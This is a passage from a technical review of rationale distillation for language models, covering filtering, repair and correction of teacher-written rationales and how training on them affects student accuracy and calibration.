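Kawabata and Sugawara tested this in the study that found valid reasoning in only 19% of solutions with right answers. Llama 2 7B wrote solutions to StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 judged them against reference facts. Llama 2 answered correctly in 59% of the solutions, so only about 11% of all solutions had both a right answer and valid reasoning. The researchers told GPT-4 to reject a rationale when in doubt, but excessive strictness doesn't seem to explain the low figure. They read 100 of the StrategyQA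 rationales it had rejected and found only 3 without an error.

They then trained verifiers on three sets of approved solutions. The first set had rationales that GPT-4 had found valid, and the second had ordinary solutions with right answers. For the third, they took solutions with wrong answers and replaced only the answer, so the reasoning was almost always bad. At test time, each verifier chose among five solutions: one valid, two with a right answer but invalid reasoning, and two with a wrong answer. Random choice would find the valid one 20% of the time.

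The verifier trained on swapped answers did little better than that, and the one trained on valid rationales did best. When the researchers replaced the ordinary solutions with valid ones, a tenth at a time, the verifier became steadily better at finding valid reasoning. Its ability to find right answers hardly changed, so measuring only answer accuracy would have missed the improvement.

GPT-4 is an expensive filter, so Kawabata and Sugawara also tried having Llama 2 choose among its own rationales. Eight right-answer solutions to a question entered a knockout tournament. Llama compared each pair five times, with the order alternating, and the majority decided which solution went through. These are the percentages of questions for which the resulting verifiers picked the valid solution:

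| Approved solutions in training | ARC | DROP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with a right answer | 38.90 | 36.02 | 30.13 |
| Tournament winners | 53.05 | 40.90 | 38.96 |

Ordinary verifiers were therefore better than chance, but they missed the valid solution more often than they found it. The tournament helped least on DROP, where questions ask for a calculation based on a passage. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer on such questions, so a correct answer is already good evidence of sound reasoning. It is probably weaker evidence in multiple-choice reading comprehension, as it was in Ho and colleagues' date problems, which also had answer options.

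The improved verifiers still selected some bad rationales. One question asks whether Disney has an association with Los Angeles County. The verifier trained on tournament winners selected a rationale that places Disney's theme parks in the county, but they are in Anaheim, which is in neighbouring Orange County. A sound rationale could have cited the company's headquarters in Burbank, which is in Los Angeles County.

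### What else a filter changes

A filter changes which questions the student sees as well as the average quality of the rationales. In CREST, a question that Llama always answered correctly could contribute sixteen rationales, while one that it never answered correctly contributed none. The follow-ups shift the mix of questions again, presumably towards those whose wrong options are easy to reject. A change in the student's score could therefore come from the rationales or from the mix of questions.

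Kawabata and Sugawara kept their three training sets the same size, so size doesn't confound the comparison. But they dropped a question from the set of valid rationales if GPT-4 rejected every one of up to 20 solutions, so that set probably has fewer hard questions. A developer who filters exam questions this strictly may end up with excellent rationales mostly for easier questions, where the student model needs the least help.

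Filtering can also favor longer rationales. When Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of candidates in a tournament from 4 to as many as 64, and the votes per match from 3 to as many as 20, the verifiers got worse at finding valid reasoning and the winning rationales got longer. They had expected the larger tournaments and extra votes to find better rationales. Llama evidently had a slight bias toward long text, and each round was another chance for that bias to decide the winner. Longer rationales also reduce the label's share of the ordinary training loss, so a length bias in the filter could affect how well the student learns the answer.

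The strictest version of CREST would also shrink the training data, keeping only 25% of the right-answer rationales for ReClor. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the student would get a quarter as many updates. A poor result could therefore come from less training rather than the loss of good rationales, since training on a random quarter of the right-answer rationales might do just as badly.

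Developers can still use a filtering experiment to decide whether a particular filter is worth using. The follow-ups in CREST took about 2.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 12 hours to generate the rationales, so even a small gain may justify them. Measuring the effect of soundness would require a controlled comparison like those in the damage experiments, but with naturally sound and unsound rationales of similar length.

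### Making the teacher argue for one answer

Repair keeps the questions that a filter would lose. One approach is to change how the teacher chooses its words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, started from 100 rationales by GPT-3 for StrategyQA. They found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Their method compares what the teacher would write for the right answer with what it would write for a wrong one. It scores each possible next token *t* as

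log *p*(*t* | label) + log [ *p*(*t* | label) / *p*(*t* | wrong answer) ],

and picks the highest. The first term favours fluent text. The second favours tokens that become more likely when the teacher sees the label.

Suppose a teacher explaining the library question has written "Most evening borrowers were". The probability that the next word is "people" is 0.3 whether the supplied answer is A or B, while the probability of "new" is 0.2 for B and 0.02 for A. Ordinary decoding picks "people". The contrastive score is about −1.2 for "people" and 0.7 for "new", so the teacher writes "new" and begins to state the fact that distinguishes B from A. "Thursday loans rose by a third" would get no such bonus, since it fits both answers.

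Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales per method. The teacher was GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Decoding | Adds information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with no answer | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82% | 63% |

That is a clear improvement, but more than a third of the best rationales still failed to support the answer, and the annotators' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.26). One of the improved rationales says that a dozen pickles are not good for high blood pressure. It gives the recommended daily sodium intake as 2,400 mg and the sodium in the pickles as about 500 mg, which is well under the limit and so supports the opposite conclusion.

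SCOTT deliberately increases the answer's influence on the text, whereas Peng and colleagues, in their work on anchoring, tried to reduce it, for example by having the teacher write a skeleton first. Both aims can make sense, because a rationale should use the facts that distinguish the label from the other options but should find them in the passage. SCOTT's four datasets have no passages, however, and contrastive decoding does not score whether a claim is true. If the invented detail that residents asked for evening hours were more likely under B than under A, the score would favour it.

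In SCOTT, the teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the corresponding wrong answer when given one. A keyword marks these examples as counterfactual, and the loss applies only to the answer. This training is meant to stop the student from predicting the label from the question alone. Wang and colleagues report that the students' answers depended more on their rationales after this training, and accuracy stayed about the same. A student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate but barely used them. Randomly replacing half the tokens in its rationales lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only about one point.

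Counterfactual training makes sound rationales more important, because a student that has learned to follow the rationale it writes will also follow any mistakes in it. The students trained on consistently false steps seem to have avoided this by ignoring the steps.

### Quoting the passage

A teacher model can't invent facts if it may only quote the passage. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to reading comprehension questions without answer options. The teacher, Google's PaLM, first added short bracketed notes so that each sentence would make sense on its own, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". It then picked one sentence as the rationale and answered the question.

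PaLM then answered the question again using only the quoted sentence, and the filter kept an item only if both answers roughly matched the label. This catches quotations that lack the necessary evidence, which an ordinary answer-match filter doesn't. For the library question, "Thursday loans have risen by a third" would leave a reader unsure between A and B, while the sentence about borrowers who had never used the library before points to B. The check works because a quotation, unlike most free-form rationales, doesn't end by naming an option.

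The student works under the same restriction. It adds the notes, selects a quotation, and answers without seeing the passage again. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Student | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the whole passage | 83.2 | 80.4 |
| Answers from a quotation with notes | 82.2 | 68.2 |
| Answers from a quotation without notes | 82.2 | 51.9 |

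On SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains the answer, the restriction lowers the score by one point. On QuoRef, where questions often require the reader to work out who "she" or "the troupe" is, it lowers the score by 12 points even with the notes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate model to check whether each rationale implied its answer. By this check, 64% of the student's rationales on QuoRef implied their answers, compared with 47% of the teacher's, so the filtered data produced a student more consistent than its teacher. When the quotation lacked the answer, however, the student often made up an answer.

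Quotations also help people check the answers. On QuoRef questions where half the system's answers were wrong, raters were faster and more accurate with a highlighted rationale than with the passage alone.

The format fits multiple choice less well. A rationale for the library question needs at least two sentences from the passage, one to support B and one to reject A. It also has to explain that C is unsupported because the passage gives no totals for any day, and there is no sentence to quote for that. A developer could use quotations for the evidence and free text for the eliminations. This would make invented facts easy to spot but would not remove bad inferences.

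### Training students to correct mistakes

A developer can also keep bad rationales in the training data and teach the student model to correct them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained students on two tasks. In the first, the student writes a rationale and an answer as usual. In the second, it receives a question, a bad rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and has to write a better rationale. ChatGPT was the teacher, and the researchers counted a rationale as good if its answer was right.

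They also gave some training items more weight than others. If *L*ᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and *L*ₐ its loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

exp( −(*L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ + |*L*ᵣ − *L*ₐ|) / τ ),

where a larger τ makes the weights more even. The paper presents the last term as a measure of how well the rationale and the answer fit together. But *L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ + |*L*ᵣ − *L*ₐ| is always twice the larger of the two losses, so the weight depends only on whichever part the student finds harder to predict. A sound rationale with unusual wording would lose weight. A fluent, flawed one that states its answer would keep it.

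The student models trained on BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of difficult tasks that Kim and colleagues used for testing. Xie and colleagues tested them on held-out questions from the same tasks and on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. About two thirds of the AGIEval questions, including some from LogiQA and the LSAT, come with a passage or short argument.

| Training | LLaMA 2 7B, same tasks | LLaMA 2 7B, AGIEval | Mistral 7B, same tasks | Mistral 7B, AGIEval |
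|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rationales | 58.5 | 24.2 | 72.5 | 32.5 |
| Correction task added | 63.1 | 30.2 | 74.4 | 36.7 |
| Weighting added | 60.9 | 27.9 | 74.1 | 36.1 |
| Both added | 69.8 | 31.7 | 75.2 | 38.5 |

The gains are consistent, but guessing would score about 22% on AGIEval, so LLaMA only rose from near chance to a little above it. SCOTT did badly in the same comparison, scoring 43.1% with LLaMA and 31.9% with Mistral on the trained tasks. This probably wasn't a full test of SCOTT, because its contrastive decoding needs the teacher's token probabilities, and Xie and colleagues list only the added counterfactual data when they describe this baseline.

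They also report that the soundness of LLaMA's rationales rose from 59.3% to 70.2%. A rationale counted as sound if another model judged that the right answer could be derived from it. A rationale that argues for the wrong answer can hardly pass that test, and the two figures are almost identical to the student's accuracy, which rose from 58.5% to 69.8%. So the soundness figures add little evidence that the reasoning behind right answers got better.

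The student models learned less about mistakes than the method's name suggests. They were barely able to classify their own rationales as right or wrong. When the researchers marked the rationales that had led to wrong answers, the models corrected 15% to 30% of those answers. On four-option questions, choosing at random among the other three options would correct about a third.

A more careful experiment on corrections had worse results. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used mathematics problems and two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They took failed attempts, had GPT-5.6-Sol find an error in each and write a hint, and cut the attempt off after the error. A copy of the student model, given the hint and a worked solution, then continued from there.

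Every continuation that Qiu and Agarwal considered reached the right answer, but GPT-5.6-Sol judged 16% of them invalid, and another 7% relied on the worked solution instead of giving a complete argument. They removed both kinds and kept the shortest remaining correction for each question, which left them with much cleaner data than Xie and colleagues had.

The baseline was a method in which the student writes an attempt and learns from the token probabilities of a copy that has seen the solution. Qiu and Agarwal replaced some or all of these updates with training on the corrections. The first two result columns give accuracy on held-out problems when the model continues from an error, and the last two give average accuracy on five mathematics competitions:

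| Training | From an error, 4B | From an error, 8B | Competitions, 4B | Competitions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 86.3 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Baseline | 93.8 | 88.5 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| 25% corrections | 92.0 | 87.9 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| 50% corrections | 89.3 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| 100% corrections | 87.7 | 86.9 | 53.2 | 60.1 |

The students learned to predict the corrections, since their loss on held-out corrections fell steadily as the share of corrections in the training data rose. But no mixture beat the baseline at recovering from an error, and training on corrections alone lowered the competition scores. This was a small pilot with 25 and 20 held-out problems, and the untrained models already solved most of them, so there was little room to improve. Choosing the shortest corrections may also have taught the students to end their reasoning too soon.

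The result shows that corrections can fail to help a student model that already reasons well, even when their answers have been verified and their reasoning checked. It doesn't refute Xie and colleagues, whose student models were weaker and had more to learn.

Qiu and Agarwal's tests of the teacher matter more for repairing a dataset. When shown a worked solution, the Qwen3 models recovered from an existing error 75% to 89% of the time. When asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the same models flagged only 13% to 26% of those that contained an error. A teacher that sees the label may likewise be able to replace a bad rationale in a reading dataset, but it may not reliably find the bad ones.

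## Effects on calibration and expressed confidence

A student model trained on flawed rationales would do less harm if its confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong, because people could then check its low-confidence answers and accept the rest. That depends on the student's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

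ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose that a student answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 1.0, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. This student got 70 questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have made its ECE zero, but nobody could have used those scores to tell which answers to check. Many researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

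### Three ways to read confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured in three ways. Option probability is the probability that the model assigns to the letter it chooses. Vote-based confidence is the share of sampled answers to the same question that choose a given option, so if seven out of ten are B, the confidence in B is 0.7. Stated confidence is the answer the model gives when asked how confident it is.

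Once a student model has written a rationale, the probability it gives each option mostly reflects which answer the rationale supports, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Suppose the student is working on the library question and has just written "The later closing time has therefore brought in new borrowers. The answer is". It is almost certain to write B next, because the rationale has already argued for B. If it had misread the passage and argued for A, it would be about as sure of A.

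Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this explanation in *The Cost of Reasoning* on models that answer questions about images. They replaced every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning with a mask symbol, then recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On questions that require outside knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 when it answered directly and 0.141 when it reasoned first. Masking the answer raised the second score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The model's answers stayed the same, and only their probabilities changed.

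Reasoning did less harm to confidence estimates based on votes across samples, since each sample has a new rationale that may reach a different answer. It improved their ranking score on three of the four datasets, in one case from 0.345 to 0.684. On the fourth, a test of recognising pet breeds, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264, and reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

### Confidence in wrong answers

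Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured option probability on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test. They prompted seven models, without fine-tuning them, to answer directly or to reason first. Reasoning raised both accuracy and confidence, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may partly reflect a ceiling, because the models were already more confident in their right answers.

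The table shows ECE for all questions and for those on which the model chose the same option both ways:

| Model | All, direct | All, reasoning first | Same option, direct | Same option, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
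| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Reasoning worsened calibration for five of the seven models across all questions, and for all seven on the questions where the chosen option stayed the same. The answers in the last two columns are identical with and without reasoning, so the increase in ECE can only come from the change in confidence.

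One of the printed examples shows that the model's confidence may depend little on the quality of its reasoning. The question asks which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), then chose bradycardia. This was correct, and the model was about 10 percentage points more confident than when it had answered directly. In another example, the model wrote a coherent but wrong rationale and then gave a wrong option a probability of 94%. After correct reasoning, the probability was usually above 99%, so it still carried some information.

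Votes have a different weakness. They reveal doubt only if a model's wrong answers vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose a student answers the library question eight times and gets it wrong four times, choosing A three times and C once. Three of the six pairs of wrong answers match, so the score is 0.5.

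Althoubi compared Qwen3 models of two sizes with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often on all five benchmarks for both models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, Qwen3-8B's matching score rose from 0.650 to 0.771. The pattern held for problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

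Reasoning also made the models err less often. On average, the share of problems they answered correctly in fewer than half of the samples fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting therefore remained about as useful overall, but when a model that reasons is wrong, its votes are more likely to go to the same wrong option.

### Stated confidence after reasoning

Evidence on stated confidence is more favourable to reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to state their confidence by choosing one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the paper prints the same number in every result for two of the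 reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode.

The comparison most relevant to fine-tuning is between the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without options, the distilled model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 72.7% and 71.8%. The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers one of two confidence levels, around 85% or 95%.

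Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when they removed those habits from the text. Many training rationales have none of these habits. A teacher that has seen the label can argue directly for the labeled answer, and a student that imitates it may never learn to consider the other options.

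*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) measures something different from this result, though the two seem to conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to estimate how confident experts were in statements about climate science, not how likely its own answer was to be right. Its estimates were 6% too high on average without reasoning and 21.3% too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning.

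### Fine-tuning with and without rationales

These studies all test models as they are, so none isolates the effect of adding rationales to the training data. Chiwei Zhu, Benfeng Xu and colleagues isolated that effect in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (May 2025). They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on each of 18 datasets, once with labels alone and once with a rationale before each label. Each training set had 20,000 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the labels, in up to ten attempts per question, and the researchers kept only rationales that ended in the right answer.

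At test time, the final answer to each question was the most common of ten sampled answers, and its share of the ten was used as the confidence. Compared with label-only training, rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but improved calibration on 12, so at least five datasets had both lower accuracy and better calibration. Shi and colleagues had also found that rationales often lower accuracy.

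These are the ECE values for the five datasets on which calibration improved most. The first four contain mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.180 | 0.215 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 0.082 | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
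| Label-only training | 0.581 | 0.612 | 0.501 | 0.525 | 0.313 |
| Training with rationales | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.096 |

On ARC-Challenge, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.313 after label-only training and 0.096 after training with rationales. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.057 when it answered directly, so training with rationales made calibration somewhat worse and label-only training made it much worse.

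Other work also finds that fine-tuning can damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training them to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration, even when accuracy rises. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) traces overconfidence to training examples that match what the model already knows.

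The training loss may explain this. If a student already gives the right letter a probability of 0.7, the loss on that letter is about 0.36, and raising the probability to 0.99 cuts it to 0.01. Training therefore keeps making the student more confident after it has learned the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rationale hinders this increase in confidence by giving the student much more text to learn. If so, the label's small weight in the loss, which Shi and colleagues blamed for lower accuracy, may also protect calibration.

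Voting across samples may also help. A label-only student that gives B a probability of 0.99 will choose B in nearly every sample, but a student that writes a rationale first can write a different one each time, so its votes are more likely to split.

### The link between accuracy and calibration

Zhu and colleagues found that the two effects of rationales were closely related. Datasets with larger gains in accuracy also had larger improvements in calibration, with a correlation of 0.97. Their fitted line is

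reduction in ECE = 0.7479 × gain in accuracy + 0.0456.

If accuracy doesn't change, the line predicts that rationales will lower ECE by about 0.046. The predicted improvement reaches zero when accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points (0.0456/0.7479).

Zhu and colleagues think task difficulty drives both effects, since rationales helped most on hard tasks. But part of the relationship between them follows from how ECE is calculated. When a student is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a point if average confidence stays the same.

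The pattern held across different models and prompts. On six of the datasets, three other student models gave correlations between 0.988 and 0.994, although the slopes and intercepts differed. Rationales from Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini led to the same conclusions, as did new prompts written by two other people. GPT-3.5 showed a similar relationship, with a slope of 0.41, when the researchers only prompted it to reason.

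Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data changed the size of the effects on three datasets, but not their direction. On QQP, where students judge whether two questions mean the same thing, rationales had raised ECE by 0.032, but with the best settings they raised it by only 0.004. On GSM8K, the improvement shrank from 0.544 to 0.394.

The researchers also replaced the rationales for three datasets with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level, so the earlier losses came from the content of the rationales and not from the extra tokens. Repeating the comparison with ECE would show whether the improvement in calibration also depends on content. This is worth testing because Wadhwa and colleagues found that even scrambled rationales can raise accuracy when they follow the label.

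None of the 18 datasets is multiple-choice reading comprehension. Two of the closest are Adversarial NLI, where the student decides whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and AG News, where it assigns a news item to one of four topics. Both use the same few options for every question, so neither has wrong options written to tempt someone who misread a particular passage.

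The main comparison also tests the presence of rationales, not their quality. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o check 360 of them. It rated all but one helpful, and a person then judged that one helpful too. But the criterion was whether a rationale helped to reach the right answer, and a rationale with false details or bad reasons for eliminating options can still do that.

### Better calibration with worse reasoning

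Medical exam questions provide the clearest evidence that calibration can improve while reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 rationales that a DeepSeek model wrote for questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. Many of the questions describe a patient, but answering them takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading.

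The researchers sampled 64 answers per question and took the majority. A model judge, Kimi-K2.6, then looked for factual errors in each step of one rationale per question:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority vote | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with an error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and also found an error rate about 13 percentage points higher after training. Wrong answers did not explain the increase, since the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even when both versions of the model chose the right option.

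In one example, the original model and the trained student both chose the right answer and discussed the same wrong option. The student confused a reduced ability to dilute urine with a reduced ability to concentrate it, but the original model got this right.

Vote shares help explain how accuracy and calibration could improve anyway. The average share of samples that chose the right option rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, but that was often enough to change the majority. In 123 of the 159 questions that went from wrong to right, the right option had been the original model's second choice. On questions the model already got right, the share of votes for the right option fell by about 2 points. An overconfident model can become better calibrated in this way without reasoning any better.

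Only 4.3% of the training rationales came from a teacher that had seen the answer, but they seem to have done disproportionate harm. On the first 500 questions, faulty steps increased by an average of 16.0 points when the student was trained with them and 11.8 points when it was trained without them. Jiang and colleagues did not report ECE for the student trained without them, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they affected calibration.

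The training rationales were not especially bad. The judge found errors in 17.3% of the teacher's steps on the test questions, a lower rate than for either version of the student. The student apparently learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get the details right. A low ECE is therefore poor evidence that a student's rationales are sound, but the experiment doesn't show what worse training rationales would have done to ECE.

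The result also depends on the task and the student. On ARC-Challenge, the share of faulty steps fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral 7B, which started with much lower accuracy on MedQA, improved in both accuracy and reasoning. On reading comprehension, reasoning could improve or worsen, because the passage gives the student the facts it needs, but the label doesn't show whether what the student writes about each option is correct.

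### Hedging and self-correction

Readers may also judge a model's confidence by its tone. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, hedged steps were about 24 percentage points more likely to contain an error than unhedged ones, both before and after training. But the number of errors rose sharply after training, while the amount of hedging hardly changed. Hedging could therefore help a reader find the weaker steps in a rationale, but not detect that the rationales as a whole had become less reliable.

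Training rationales that mention the supplied answer can also change a student's tone. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (October 2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 patient histories along with the correct diagnoses. The teacher often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter student on the original rationales and another on copies with only those phrases removed.

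Neither student saw the diagnosis at test time, but the one trained on the original rationales still claimed to know the "ground truth" in 33.9% of its responses. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases. These are the results for 2,000 patients:

| Measure | Original rationales | Filtered rationales | Teacher, without the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
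| Self-corrections per response | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Expressions of uncertainty per response | 4.53 | 2.12 | 4.09 |
| Confident assertions per response | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Filtering cut self-corrections from 0.83 to 0.15 per response and halved the expressions of uncertainty. Singh and colleagues suggest that the student trained on unfiltered rationales was contradicting a label it had made up, as in "wait, the ground truth says X, but...". If so, its extra hedging came from the bad training text rather than from careful thought.

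The study did not measure expected calibration error (ECE), so it can't establish which student was better calibrated. The unfiltered student corrected itself 1.51 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The ratio for the filtered student was 1.34, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.95, so it may have corrected itself no more often when it was wrong. Self-corrections that are more common in wrong answers give readers a useful warning, though Singh and colleagues describe the higher ratios as miscalibration.

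The task was open-ended diagnosis without answer options, and each student model came from a single training run. The students' accuracy was also very low. A keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39.4% of the time, about twice as often as the better student.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoning model acting as a teacher in mathematics hedged far less when it could see a full solution. The average number of uses of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. The responses were also much shorter, so the rate per thousand tokens fell less steeply, from about 14 to 5.

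Kim, Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on responses written without the solution and 20.2% after training on those written with it. They attribute the drop to a lack of expressions of uncertainty, which often come just before a model notices a mistake. The difference in length between the two kinds of response could also explain much of the drop, and the comparison measured accuracy, not calibration.

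The medical and mathematical results may be compatible. After Singh and colleagues removed the "ground truth" phrases, their student hedged only about half as much as the teacher did when it was not shown the diagnosis. This is expected if showing a teacher the answer generally makes its writing more confident, although the student was also a smaller and different model.

Students can also inherit overconfidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained students on the same material but with different confidence scores as targets. It also used a classifier to predict the source model's errors from its internal activations. On the questions where the classifier predicted the most errors, the source model was right 14.1% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.675. On these questions, a student trained on the source model's stated scores reported 0.756, while one trained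 on the classifier's estimates reported 0.295. A dataset full of phrases like "B is clearly correct" might teach similar overconfidence, though this experiment used numerical scores.

### The untested combination

No published experiment appears to have varied the soundness of rationales in multiple-choice reading comprehension and measured the effect on calibration. Even *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, which compared student models trained on correct and false steps, reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 but no measure of confidence. Sampling ten answers per question from each student model would have been enough to calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

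In such an experiment, the kind of error would probably matter as well as the number of errors. If each flawed rationale contains a different misreading of its passage, the student's samples might disagree, which would lower its vote-based confidence. But if the rationales repeat the same error, such as treating every rise in library loans as proof of new borrowers, all ten samples could choose the same wrong option. Vote-based confidence would then be 1.0, and option probability would probably be close to 1, because each sampled rationale would have named its answer before the student chose a letter.
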